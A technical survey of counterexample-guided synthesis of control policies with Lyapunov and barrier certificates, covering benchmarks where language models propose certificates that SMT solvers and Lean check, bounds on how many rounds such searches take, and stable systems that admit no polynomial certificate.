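Fejlek and Ratschan (2022), in *Computation of Feedback Control Laws Based on Switched Tracking of Demonstrations*, learn a certificate and a separate policy that follows stored demonstrations and switches between them. They keep the policy separate because one derived from a control Lyapunov function may not perform as well as the demonstrator on the user's cost function. They tested the method on systems with up to 12 state variables, but they check the result by sampling.

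### Which route to choose

Genetic programming gives a more readable policy because the formula has only a few terms. A policy derived from a control Lyapunov function V is also a formula, but to see what it does, a reader has to work out the slope of V in each variable. For the cart with the rotating arm, V has ten terms.

Genetic programming also needs less advance knowledge of the solution's form. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan fix the terms of V, and the search fails if no combination of them works. A grammar lets the number and degree of the terms grow. But Verdier and Mazo still had to add a lot of knowledge to the grammar, such as the edge term for the converter, and they recommend using the method with expert insight.

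The demonstrator route has handled larger systems, with up to eight state variables. dReal slowed Verdier and Mazo down when the policy measured the state only at intervals, because the proof then has to track the last measurement and the time since it. For a system with three state variables, this makes seven variables in total, and dReal exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate. But dReal can handle sines directly, while Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan replace them with polynomials, so their proofs apply to the approximate model. Their solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results need the usual exact check.

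Genetic programming can miss an existing solution, as it did in seven of the ten converter runs. The demonstrator loop stops after a bounded number of iterations if the learner chooses its candidates carefully, but stopping without an answer does not prove that the problem has no solution. In the spinning-point example, if the user allowed only negative values of c, the demonstration u = 1 at (1, 0) would rule out every candidate, including the valid c = −1.

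## Can a language model propose the policy and the certificate?

The searches in the previous section require the user to fix part of the answer in advance, such as the terms of the certificate or the grammar of the policy. A language model can instead write a complete policy and certificate, including the constants, from a description of the system without a template.

The verifier still decides whether to accept them, so a wrong formula wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

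### Asking for both at once

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, assembled 100 safety problems with between one and eight state variables. In 68 of them the dynamics contain a free action, so the model has to supply a policy along with the barrier certificate. Their loop works as follows:

1. A program searches a database of solved problems for a similar one and adds it, with its certificate, to the prompt as an example.
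2. The language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a policy.
3. The program tests the barrier conditions at 5,000 sampled states and discards the candidate if any state violates one.
4. SMT solvers search the whole state space for violations. If they prove that there are none, the loop ends.
5. Otherwise the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples, and revises its candidate.

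The model can revise its first formula up to four times. In the first two revisions it adjusts only the coefficients, and in the last two it may also add or remove terms. It then starts again with a different kind of formula, for up to five rounds in total, so it can propose as many as 25 candidates per problem.

With Claude Sonnet 4, a single prompt solved 41 problems and the full loop solved 90. With ChatGPT-4o, a single prompt solved 17 and the full loop solved 46. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the loop. Of the 90 solutions, 49 were the model's first candidate, 14 were revisions of it, and 27 came only after the model had started again.

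One of the joint solutions is for a system with four state variables. It starts within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 2.5. The dynamics are on the left and the model's policy is on the right:

```
dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁                                 u₁ = −3x₁ − 1.5x₂
dx₂/dt = −0.95 sin x₁ − 0.02x₂ + 0.01x₃ + u₂     u₂ = −3x₂ + 0.8 sin x₁
dx₃/dt = −0.1x₃ + 0.02x₁ + u₃                    u₃ = −3x₃ − 0.05x₁
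dx₄/dt = −0.03x₄ + 0.01x₂ + u₄                   u₄ = −3x₄ − 0.02x₂
```

The certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4. Substituting the policy gives, for example, dx₂/dt = −0.15 sin x₁ − 3.02x₂ + 0.01x₃. Each variable shrinks at about three times its own size per second, and the remaining terms are too small to stop B from falling. (When a solver cannot handle a sine, the verifier may replace it with a Taylor polynomial, so some of the 90 proofs apply only to an approximate system. Here the sine term is so small that the proof holds either way.)

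The solution is correct, but the problem is easy because the policy has an unlimited control input for each state variable and can overpower the dynamics. A pendulum's controller has only one input, often limited, for its two state variables.

Many of the other problems are easy too. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 for their own benchmark. They dropped 54 for reasons such as the policy being able to cancel the nonlinear terms or the extra variables having no real effect, and another 14 because they were close variants of others. Of the 32, 18 have a free action, and in 17 of these the policy has an unlimited action for every state variable. Another has no action and moves 99% of the way to the origin in a single step. The 90% success rate is therefore weak evidence about harder joint problems, such as those in the previous section.

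### Adding a proof assistant

SMT solvers often fail on certificates or dynamics that contain functions such as cosine, so LLM2Cert, the system Cao and colleagues built, adds a second verifier, Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks a written proof step by step against the rules of logic. It doesn't search for a violating state and has no tolerance δ, but it needs a written proof, which the language model in LLM2Cert also writes.

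The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, if the system has a free action, a policy. A program turns the proposal into a list of conditions and tests them at about 5,000 sampled states. If none fails, the program sends each condition either to the SMT solvers, which get 30 seconds each, or straight to Lean. A condition also goes to Lean if the solvers time out or return "δ-satisfiable".

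The model then has up to six rounds and 15 minutes to write a proof that Lean accepts. It can change the proof but not the statement, and the program rejects any proof that contains gaps or extra axioms. If a condition fails or remains unproved, the model receives the counterexamples or error messages and can propose a new candidate, up to five in 40 minutes.

Cao and colleagues accept an "unsatisfiable" answer from an SMT solver as a proof without checking it in Lean, so the result still relies on the solvers being correct. They did use Lean to prove the general theorems that connect the conditions to safety and stability.

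### A certificate that needed Lean

Cao and colleagues illustrate the process with a BarrierBench system to which they added limits on the actions:

*dx/dt = y + u*
*dy/dt = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v*

Both actions, u and v, must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). With the safe side at B ≤ 0, the model's proposal is

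*B = x² + y² − 1, u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²).*

It has to meet four conditions:

1. Both actions stay within their limits at every state. This holds because x/(1 + x²) is never larger than 1/2 in size. A linear policy would exceed the limits far from the origin.
2. B ≤ 0 at every initial state. Here B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.
3. B > 0 at every unsafe state. The nearest one is about 1.83 from the origin, where B is about 2.34.
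4. B falls at every state where B = 0.

The SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal does, but it needs a finite range for each variable, and this system's state space is the whole plane. That left cvc5, which timed out. (A small change to the query might have been enough. B = 0 means x² + y² = 1, so both variables lie between −1 and 1, and adding these bounds would have given dReal the ranges it needs.)

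The model then wrote a proof for Lean. Under this policy, B changes at the rate

*−2x²/(1 + x²) − 2y²/(1 + y²) + (1.4 − 0.2x²)·xy − 0.4(1 + cos x)·y².*

The proof bounds each term on the circle x² + y² = 1:

- Both denominators are at most 2, so the first two terms are at most −x² and −y², which add up to −1.
- The product xy is at most 1/2 and the bracket before it lies between 1.2 and 1.4, so the third term is at most 0.7.
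- The cosine is at least −1, so the last term is at most 0.

The rate is therefore at most −1 + 0.7 = −3/10 everywhere on the boundary. The proof depends on the policy, because without it the first two terms disappear and B would rise at a rate of about 0.3 where x and y are both 0.71.

The model's first idea was correct, so this run involved no counterexamples. All its errors were in how it wrote the idea and the proof. It first wrote "B = ..." where the program expected only the formula. Lean then rejected its first proof because it used an incomplete theorem name and its second because it misapplied a theorem, and accepted the third.

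### How much the loop adds

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems. They took 80 from earlier work and made 11 by modifying existing problems, for example by adding limits on the actions. They designed the other 14, which have five to ten state variables. The full system solved 81 problems, or 77%. It solved 45 of the 54 safety problems but only 7 of the 13 that required an invariant set.

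With only the SMT solvers as verifiers, the system solved 57 problems, and with only Lean it solved 60. Cao and colleagues also report that a single proposal without feedback solved 63. They got this number by counting the problems that the full system solved without needing feedback, not by running a separate experiment. It is higher than 57 and 60 because the single proposals had both verifiers available, while the other two configurations had feedback but only one verifier. The full system's other 18 successes needed feedback, which includes repairs to Lean proofs as well as new candidates.

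Cao and colleagues also tested the verifiers separately on the 81 successful certificates, giving each up to 15 minutes per condition. The SMT solvers alone proved 59 certificates, including all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 others. Lean alone proved 64. The solvers took about 4 seconds per proved certificate and Lean took almost 10 minutes, so it makes sense to save Lean for conditions the solvers can't prove. In the full run, Lean handled 43 of the 296 conditions.

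In the published list, only 37 of the 105 systems have a free action, so most of the problems do not ask for a policy. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 37 LLM2Cert solved, so its success rate on problems that require both a policy and a certificate is unknown. Fourteen of the 37 also limit the actions. The 81 successful proofs contain nine conditions about such limits, which suggests that LLM2Cert solved about nine of those 14.

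Six of the 24 failures ended before the model produced a usable candidate. The other 18 reached Lean, where 10 ran out of time. The program confirmed a violation in only three of the 24, so many of the remaining candidates may be valid but unproved certificates.

### Rechecking earlier certificates under exact conditions

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools, which between them could handle 51 of the 105 problems. For 19 of these, at least one tool reported a certificate, but only 11 of the 19 certificates passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them under the exact conditions.

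Many tools relax the conditions on a Lyapunov function V near the target, commonly by leaving out a small ball around it. Both V and its rate of change are 0 at the target, so a solver that allows an error δ can always find an apparent violation nearby. For V(s) = s², the solver searches for a nonzero s with s² ≤ 0, and if δ is 0.001, it can accept s = 0.03. Fossil 2.0, which trains neural certificates, leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 in one example. A proof that leaves out the ball can show that trajectories get close to the target, but not that they converge to it.

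Four of the eight rejected certificates failed because the solver returned "δ-satisfiable" under the exact conditions. The other four came from SynNLF, a tool that checks polynomial Lyapunov functions by floating-point sum-of-squares programming with small numerical tolerances, and did not pass without those tolerances.

These eight certificates may still be valid, since neither kind of failure refutes them. Cao and colleagues rechecked each certificate with the type of verifier its own tool uses, so they did not use Lean to help verify any of them. LLM2Cert proved 40 of the same 51 problems under the exact conditions, but missed two for which an earlier tool had reported a certificate.

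### Policies as Python code

A language model can also write ordinary code instead of a single formula. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Python policies for hot steel rolling. A mill presses a heated slab to a target thickness in at most 25 passes. For each pass, the policy chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

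In each round of this search, the model suggests three strategies, picks one and writes the code. It then receives detailed results from a physics simulator on eight scenarios. The search uses neither a verifier nor a certificate. Over 52 runs, the best policy reached an average reward of 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one.

Siboni and colleagues then used Z3 to check 174 of the policies. For every one of them, Z3 proved three properties for all valid inputs:

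- The policy never asks to remove more thickness than remains above the target.
- It never asks for more than the limit for a single pass.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

A full audit, including other tests, took a median of 0.05 seconds per policy. It was fast partly because the proofs concern only the program's output for a given input. The formulas don't model the steel or the mill, so the proofs don't cover the closed-loop system. In 81 test cases, the best policy exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written policy. The three properties don't rule this out, because force and torque depend on the physics as well as the action.

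The best policy can also get stuck. Siboni and colleagues tested it on 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search, and in five it never finished. In one of these, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, just over the 3.4 mm limit for the next pass, so the program skipped the branch that finishes the slab. The next branch set a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm. The state stayed the same, and the policy repeated the same action until the passes ran out.

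Neither the reward during the search nor the three proofs revealed this, because a policy that stops making progress never removes too much. Siboni and colleagues suggest another property: if at least 1 mm remains and the limit allows it, the policy must request a reduction of at least 1 mm. If the mill carries out each request and the limit always allows 1 mm, the remaining thickness acts much like a Lyapunov function, falling by at least 1 mm per pass until less than 1 mm is left.

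The audit tool also had errors. It translates each Python function into a formula for Z3, and an early version kept outdated values when it met code it could not translate. As a result, it "proved" a fourth property for 63 policies, including the best one, by checking a constant instead of the policy's real output. Siboni and colleagues fixed the error before reporting their results. Verifying generated code therefore requires a correct translation as well as a sound solver.

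### Do counterexamples help a language model?

In the worked example from the second section, the counterexample x = 3 forced the learner to drop every policy u = −kx with k below 0.2. A language model would receive the same counterexample as text but could still propose k = 0.15, which fails at the same state. A program can catch this by testing each new candidate on the stored counterexamples, but it can't ensure that the model's next proposal is better.

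The BarrierBench results don't show whether counterexamples help, because the full loop gives the model counterexamples, solved examples and up to 25 attempts, while the single prompt gives it none of these. A fair test would allow the same number of attempts with and without counterexamples. Cao and colleagues did not run such a test either.

Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, did try prompts with and without counterexamples, but for ordinary software. Their system looks for loop invariants in C programs, which are conditions that hold before and after every pass through a loop. One of their examples, slightly rewritten, is:

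```
x = 1;  y = any integer
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x;  x = x + 1; }
assert y < 10
```

The model might propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The verifier rejects this because y can start at any value. The system splits the proposal and checks each part. The second part, "either x = 1 or x + y = 11", holds on every pass. When the loop ends, x is 11 or more, so y is at most 0, which proves the assertion.

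If the parts that hold are not enough, the next prompt lists which parts the verifier has proved, refuted or left undecided. Pirzada and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's concrete counterexamples to the prompt. They report, without giving figures, that this did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. They suggest that models lose track of information in longer prompts, and that the list of refuted parts already contains enough information.

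This is limited evidence about control problems. Pirzada and colleagues used open models that run on a single local machine, and they added the counterexamples to prompts that already described the failure in another way. Counterexamples might help more with stronger models or when the model receives no other feedback.

Splitting proposals and starting from simple invariants the system had already proved helped the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 342 of 499 problems with these additions and 307 without them. The strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, improved only from 428 to 431, and 431 is the best of three runs.

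The evidence is clearer for feedback on failed proofs. Cao and colleagues took 26 conditions for which the model's first Lean proof had failed and gave it up to 15 minutes to repair each proof. The model repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, and 17 when given Lean's raw error messages. It repaired 21 when given a report that classified the error, located it, stated what was left to prove and suggested matching theorems for unknown names. Error messages may be easier to use than counterexamples because they point to the step that has to change. A counterexample shows one state where the certificate fails, but not which part of the formula to change.

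## Is the search guaranteed to stop?

The language-model loops in the previous section always stop because their designers set limits, such as 25 candidates or 40 minutes. A user whose search hits such a limit can't tell whether a longer run would have succeeded. Some other loops come with a proof that they stop without such limits, and a few of these proofs also establish what an unsuccessful search means.

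### Three reasons for an unsuccessful search

In the one-dimensional example, an action u between −1 and 1 moves the state x to 1.2x + u. Small changes to this example show three reasons why a search may find nothing.

One possibility is that no safe policy exists. Suppose the system starts with |x| at most 6 instead of 3, and a state is unsafe if |x| is 7 or more. From x = 6, even full braking (u = −1) leads to 6.2, 6.44, 6.73 and 7.07. Every start above 5 eventually becomes unsafe, because each step multiplies the distance from 5 by at least 1.2, whatever the action. From 5.01, full braking delays the failure until step 30, so short simulations would miss it.

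A safe policy may also exist outside the class that the user chose. With the original limits, u = −0.25x is safe. But suppose the sketch is "return k", which applies the same action in every state, and the certificate is again x² − 9. At x = 3, k must be at most −0.6, and at x = −3, it must be at least 0.6. These two counterexamples rule out every k, so the loop stops with a proof that this sketch has no solution. In the version that starts from 6, with the certificate x² − 36, the single counterexample x = 6 rules out every policy u = −kx. Both searches end with the message that no parameters fit, which doesn't show whether the user needs a better sketch, as in the first case, or stronger brakes, as in the second.

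The third reason is that the verifier cannot confirm a correct candidate. For example, a solver with tolerance δ may reject the safe policy u = −kx with k = 0.2 and return the spurious counterexample x = 3. The learner stores x = 3, but k = 0.2 meets the exact condition there, so the learner can propose it again. This loop can repeat forever unless the learner tightens the conditions at its stored states, as Verdier and Mazo do.

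A timeout doesn't show which reason applies. Zhu and colleagues tried certificates of different degrees, with a limit of two hours. For the pendulum, they found none of degree two but needed only 23 seconds with degree four. For a platoon of eight cars, with 16 state variables, degree two took about three minutes and degree eight timed out. A sketch of degree eight includes every polynomial of degree two, so it did contain a certificate for the program they had already verified. The solver probably timed out because the problem was too large, since a polynomial of degree eight in 16 variables has 735,471 coefficients, compared with 153 for degree two.

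### Finitely many candidates

The loop has to stop if there are finitely many candidates and the verifier is exact. The learner only proposes candidates that pass at every stored counterexample, so it cannot propose a rejected candidate again. Each round therefore removes at least one candidate, and a search among n candidates takes at most n rounds.

Suppose k in the original example can only be a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1, which gives 101 candidates. If the learner starts at 0 and each counterexample removes only the current candidate, it fails 20 times before it reaches 0.2, the first safe value. If the verifier returns x = 3 in the first round, that state removes all 20 unsafe values at once.

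In practice, a single counterexample often removes many candidates. In *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches*, Češka, Hensel and colleagues (2019) used only a few thousand verification queries to explore millions of candidate programs that make random choices, so each query must have settled hundreds of candidates or more on average.

Without such reductions, a guarantee that the search will stop has little practical value. Every search on a computer is finite because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but a policy with two 32-bit constants has about 18 billion billion versions.

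*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) gives a lower bound on the number of counterexamples. The bound is the teaching dimension of the program class, the smallest number of examples with which a teacher could single out any program in it. For the lookup table in the second section, this is 256, one example for each entry, so choosing better counterexamples could not have brought the number below that. Control problems are often easier in this respect because many policies are acceptable and the learner doesn't have to single one out.

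### Infinitely many candidates

With real-valued constants, a loop can run forever even if every counterexample is genuine and most candidates are correct. Suppose the learner in the original example always picks the smallest k that fits its list. It starts with 0.1, and the verifier returns x ≈ 2.79, which requires k to be at least 0.125. The learner proposes 0.125, and the next counterexample, x ≈ 2.82, requires at least 0.1375. If each increase is half the previous one, k approaches 0.15 and never reaches 0.2, although every value from 0.2 upwards is safe.

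Jha and Seshia study which classes of programs a counterexample-guided loop can learn when the number of candidates is infinite. In their model, a program accepts some behaviors and rejects the rest. The learner receives a stream of correct behaviors, along with counterexamples, which are behaviors its current candidate wrongly accepts. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it reaches a correct program and never changes it again. The results concern whether the learner succeeds, not how long it takes.

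Jha and Seshia prove that having the verifier always return the smallest counterexample does not change which classes the learner can learn, whether or not the learner's memory is limited.

Jha and Seshia also consider a verifier that returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some correct behavior the learner has already seen. This resembles testing a system for no longer than its longest known good run. For a learner with unlimited memory, such a verifier is strictly worse than one without the size limit, because it never reports a candidate's wrong behaviors if they are all larger than the correct ones. With limited memory, neither kind of verifier is better overall, since some classes are learnable only with the size limit and others only without it. Jha and Seshia describe this result as counterintuitive.

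This model is much more general than a search for polynomial coefficients. For that narrower problem, there are bounds on the number of rounds.

### Cutting through the center

The learner that crept towards 0.15 always chose a value at the edge of the remaining range, so a counterexample could remove very little. If it picks the middle value instead, each counterexample removes at least half of the range, because any state that rules out one value of k in this example also rules out all smaller ones. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the correct values fill an interval of length 0.001. The learner can then fail at most nine times, because a tenth failure would leave a range shorter than 0.001, and no counterexample removes a correct value.

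This guarantee requires the correct values to fill an interval of some minimum length. If only k = 1/3 were correct, the learner might try 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, getting closer without ever reaching it.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan extend this argument to r coefficients in their search for a control Lyapunov function V, where a demonstrator supplies an action at each counterexample. Each candidate V is a point in an r-dimensional box, and its coordinates are the coefficients of V, each between −Δ and Δ. A counterexample and its demonstrated action give linear inequalities on the coefficients, and the current point violates at least one of them. The remaining candidates all satisfy that inequality, so they lie on one side of its flat boundary. Shifting the boundary to pass through the current point would remove less of the region but keep those candidates on the same side.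 Every counterexample therefore removes at least as much of the region as a parallel cut through the current point.

To make sure that such a cut removes enough, the learner chooses the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which it can find by convex optimization. A theorem by Tarasov and colleagues then says that at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume remains. (The fraction must be larger for one or two coefficients. Halving an interval leaves 1/2, not 0, and a cut through the center of a triangle, parallel to a side, can leave 5/9.)

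Suppose that the functions that agree with every possible demonstration include a whole cube with sides of length 2δ. No counterexample removes any part of this cube. If the search is still running after j rounds, then

*(2δ)ʳ ≤ remaining volume ≤ (1 − 1/r)ʲ · (2Δ)ʳ.*

Taking logarithms and solving for j gives

*j ≤ r · ln(Δ/δ) / −ln(1 − 1/r) ≤ r² · ln(Δ/δ).*

The last step uses −ln(1 − 1/r) ≥ 1/r, so the number of rounds is at most about r² times a logarithm. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) first proved a bound of this form in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*.

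Their later paper improves it by measuring the ellipsoid instead of the region. A cut through its center reduces the volume of the largest ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of what it was, whatever the number of coefficients. If the suitable functions include a ball of radius δ, this ball always fits inside the region, so the largest ellipsoid can never be smaller than the ball. This limits the number of rounds to

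*r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8) ≈ 8.5 · r · ln(Δ/δ),*

which grows in proportion to r instead of r².

The experiments used Δ = 100 and δ = 0.001, so the logarithm is about 11.5. A quadratic V in four state variables has ten coefficients, which gives bounds of about 1,093 and 977 rounds. The successful searches were much shorter:

| System | Coefficients | Bound from the region | Bound from the ellipsoid | Actual rounds |
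|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 10 | 1,093 | 977 | 50 |
| Cart on a spring with a rotating arm | 10 | 1,093 | 977 | 76 |
| Fan-driven aircraft, hovering | 21 | 4,955 | 2,053 | 124 |
| Two wheeled robots | 36 | 14,713 | 3,519 | 81 |

The bounds assume that every cut passes through the center and that the search continues until almost nothing is left. Real counterexamples often cut deeper, and the search can succeed before then.

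The center of the largest ball inside the region is easier to compute but comes with no such bound. With it, the search for the two robots took 759 rounds instead of 81. The center of gravity would guarantee that each cut removes at least 36% of the volume, but it takes a great deal of computation to find.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also tried having the verifier look for the worst violation instead of any violation. This reduced the number of rounds but increased the total time on all eight of their problems. For the two robots, the search took 66 rounds instead of 81, but 133 minutes instead of 46.

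### What an unsuccessful search proves

If the ellipsoid becomes smaller than a ball of radius δ, the search stops without an answer. This proves that no ball of that size contains only functions that agree with the demonstrator. A valid function may still exist if its neighbors fail or if it needs actions other than those the demonstrator chose. The 2017 paper omitted the second possibility. It required only that all functions within δ be valid, but in the spinning-point example a demonstration ruled out the valid function with c = −1. The later version therefore also requires those functions to agree with the demonstrator.

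The verifier's approximations also make a failed search weaker evidence that no valid function exists, because the search treats monomial values that no real state produces as constraints. On the cart with the rotating arm, the search with a coarse verifier stopped after 118 rounds without finding a valid function, although one of the same form existed.

A user who suspects that the form of V is too simple can raise its degree. By a known theorem, if the demonstrator's policy is smooth and drives the system to the target exponentially fast, some polynomial is a valid control Lyapunov function on a bounded region and agrees with the demonstrator. But the theorem gives no limit on the degree, so when the search fails at one degree, the user can't tell whether it will succeed at the next.

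### A different center

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to prove that systems with a fixed policy are stable. The candidates are quadratic functions of the current state and, if necessary, the next few states. A matrix with n rows holds the coefficients. The learner chooses the analytic center, the point that maximizes the product of its margins to all the constraints. This method can directly handle the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, even though that constraint is not flat.

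If the valid matrices include a ball of radius ε, the search succeeds within a number of rounds proportional to n³/ε². This bound grows much faster than the ellipsoid bound as the ball shrinks. Halving ε quadruples the n³/ε² bound, whereas halving δ adds only about 59 rounds to the ellipsoid bound when there are ten coefficients.

The search is not guaranteed to stop if no valid matrix exists, because the remaining region could keep shrinking without ever becoming empty. It still stopped when Chen and colleagues tried it on a two-variable system whose policy amounts to a program with 211 branches, each a linear rule plus a constant. Using only the current state, the search proved after 4 rounds and 1.7 seconds that no valid function of that form existed. Adding the next state gave the same result after 7 rounds and 28 seconds. With the next two states, the search found a valid function in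 14 rounds, but took 73 minutes.

They then described the same closed-loop system to the verifier without listing the 211 branches. The search now took 20 rounds but only about 6 minutes. A bound on the number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to the running time, because the time per round can vary far more.

### When the policy is also unknown

These bounds no longer apply when the policy also has unknown constants. In the spinning-point example, the policy "return k" has k between −1 and 1, and V = x² + cxy + y² has c between −2 and 2. Suppose the learner starts at the center of this rectangle, with k = 0 and c = 0, and the verifier returns the state (1, 0). V falls there only if ck is positive, which leaves two opposite quarters of the rectangle. Any line through the center either separates these quarters or cuts through both, so a learner that keeps only one side of the line throws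 away candidates that may be correct.

Searching each quarter separately doesn't solve the problem. At the state (1, −0.5), V falls if

*0.75ck − 0.5c + 0.5 > 0.*

The pairs k = 0.01, c = 1 and k = 0.3, c = 1.8 both meet this condition, but the pair halfway between them, k = 0.155, c = 1.4, does not. The region is therefore no longer convex, even within one quarter, so the volume argument does not apply. The demonstrator avoids this by fixing the action.

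The algorithm by Kong and colleagues, which narrows whole ranges of parameter values, is guaranteed to stop even without convexity. But it may have to split the range of every parameter, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Loops without a bound

The covering loop of Zhu and colleagues, which adds a branch for each uncovered initial state, can run forever in the version of the example that starts from 6. Suppose it picks the initial state 5.5. No policy is safe from there, so the proof fails for the whole initial set and for every smaller region around 5.5, and the loop never stops halving the region. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not terminate, because the region can become arbitrarily small. They suggest that repeated failure around a state probably means the oracle is unsafe from there or the sketch is too simple.

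The loop did stop on all fifteen benchmarks, with at most four branches and after at most about 20 minutes. A user could also set a minimum region size. The loop would then skip the states it could not cover, and the branches it had already verified would remain valid for the rest.

VEL, which adjusts a program's constants to reduce a loss computed from reachable sets, can get stuck at a positive loss. Suppose the loss in the one-dimensional example is the amount by which the next state may exceed the initial range. In the version that starts from 6, the loss can't fall below 0.2, because full braking from 6 leads to 6.2. With the original limits, a safe policy exists, but the loss can still get stuck at 0.6 if the verifier doesn't split the initial set. In both cases, the user sees only that the loss has stopped falling.

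When genetic programming reaches its generation limit, running it again may help, since each run starts from a different random population. Verdier and Mazo observed a success rate of three in ten on the boost converter. If that is the true rate, ten new runs would all fail about 3% of the time. But no number of failed runs proves that a solution doesn't exist.

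## Which safe policies can a given kind of certificate not prove?

Even a search that always stops and uses an exact verifier will reject a safe policy that has no certificate of the chosen form. Some certificate usually exists, but it may have a different form. The first section gave a barrier certificate for every safe discrete-time system, and converse Lyapunov theorems show that, under mild conditions, every stable system has a smooth Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) point out in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* that this function need not be a polynomial, even if the dynamics are.

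A stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Beyond linear systems, there is no such guarantee.

### A stable system without a polynomial certificate

Suppose that dx/dt = xy + u and dy/dt = −y, and that the policy is u = −x. The closed-loop system is then

*dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.*

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo presented this system in 2011, and Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) discuss it in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin, because V changes at the rate

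*2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²] / (1 + x²),*

which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

No polynomial can prove this, because x can grow very large before it shrinks. A trajectory from (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at time ln k. From (20, 20), for example, x grows to about 178 million in three time units. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the first for every k above 1. But a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows no faster than a power of k, while its value at (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially, so it can't meet this requirement for large k. (If the polynomial does not depend on x where y = 1, starting from (k, ck) for another constant c gives the same contradiction.) The logarithm avoids the problem by compressing large values of x. Between the two points in the example, V falls from about 406 to 39.

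*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) proves that no ratio of two polynomials works as a certificate for this system either.

The growth argument relies on starting points arbitrarily far away, so it doesn't apply to a bounded region. The function x² + cy² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − y) − 2cy², which is negative away from the origin when y < 1. If the initial states have |y| at most 0.9 and x in any bounded range, a large enough c gives a valid quadratic certificate. More generally, Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a result by Peet that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on a bounded region if trajectories near the target converge exponentially.

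Changing the policy also solves the problem. With u = −x − xy, the xy term cancels, leaving ẋ = −x, and x² + y² is a Lyapunov function. A joint search over policies and certificates could find this pair, but a search that fixed u = −x first could not.

### A counterexample at every scale

Restricting the region does not help with the system that Liu and Fitzsimmons published in July 2026:

*dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³*
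*dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³*

Every term has degree three, which makes the system homogeneous. Doubling the state multiplies the velocity by eight without changing its direction, so trajectories have the same shape at every distance from the origin.

With r as the distance from the origin and θ as the angle, the equations become

*dr/dt = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), dθ/dt = r².*

The trajectory circles the origin. In each half-turn, r grows by a factor of about 34 and shrinks by a factor of about 790, so the trajectory converges to the origin. In the function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ), the exponential factor offsets the temporary growth in r, so H decreases at the rate 2r²H.

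A polynomial cannot vary enough with the angle to do this. Suppose that P is a polynomial Lyapunov function whose terms all have degree 2N. Then P = r²ᴺp(θ) for some positive function p, and P never rises only if

*g(θ) ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ, where g = p′/(2Np).*

The proof uses the second Fourier coefficient, which measures how strongly a function varies twice per turn. The right side of the inequality has a coefficient of size 2.5. The coefficient of g is always below 1 in size, because on the unit circle p is a product of at most N factors that each contribute less than 1/N. The gap between the two sides is never negative and averages 1 over a full turn, so its coefficient is at most 1 in size. Since the right side is the sum of g and the gap, its coefficient would have to be less than 2 in size, which contradicts the value of 2.5.

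Liu and Fitzsimmons extend the argument to every function that equals its power series near the origin, which also rules out formulas built from polynomials, sines and exponentials of polynomials. The result holds for any region around the origin, however small.

Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. The new example disproves this in the smallest possible case, with two variables and degree three. Earlier systems with no polynomial certificate even near the target were not homogeneous. One, by Bacciotti and Rosier, needed an irrational coefficient, and another, in Ahmadi and El Khadir's *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), had degree seven. The new example remains a counterexample when two of its parameters change slightly, so it doesn't depend on a numerical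 coincidence. Liu and Fitzsimmons found it with the language model GPT-5.6-Sol Pro, and a Lean proof confirms the result.

A ratio of polynomials does work for this system:

*R = (x² + y²) · [(x² − xy + y²) / (x² + xy + y²)]⁵.*

Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable homogeneous system has a certificate of this kind, and that semidefinite programming can find one if the dynamics are polynomial.

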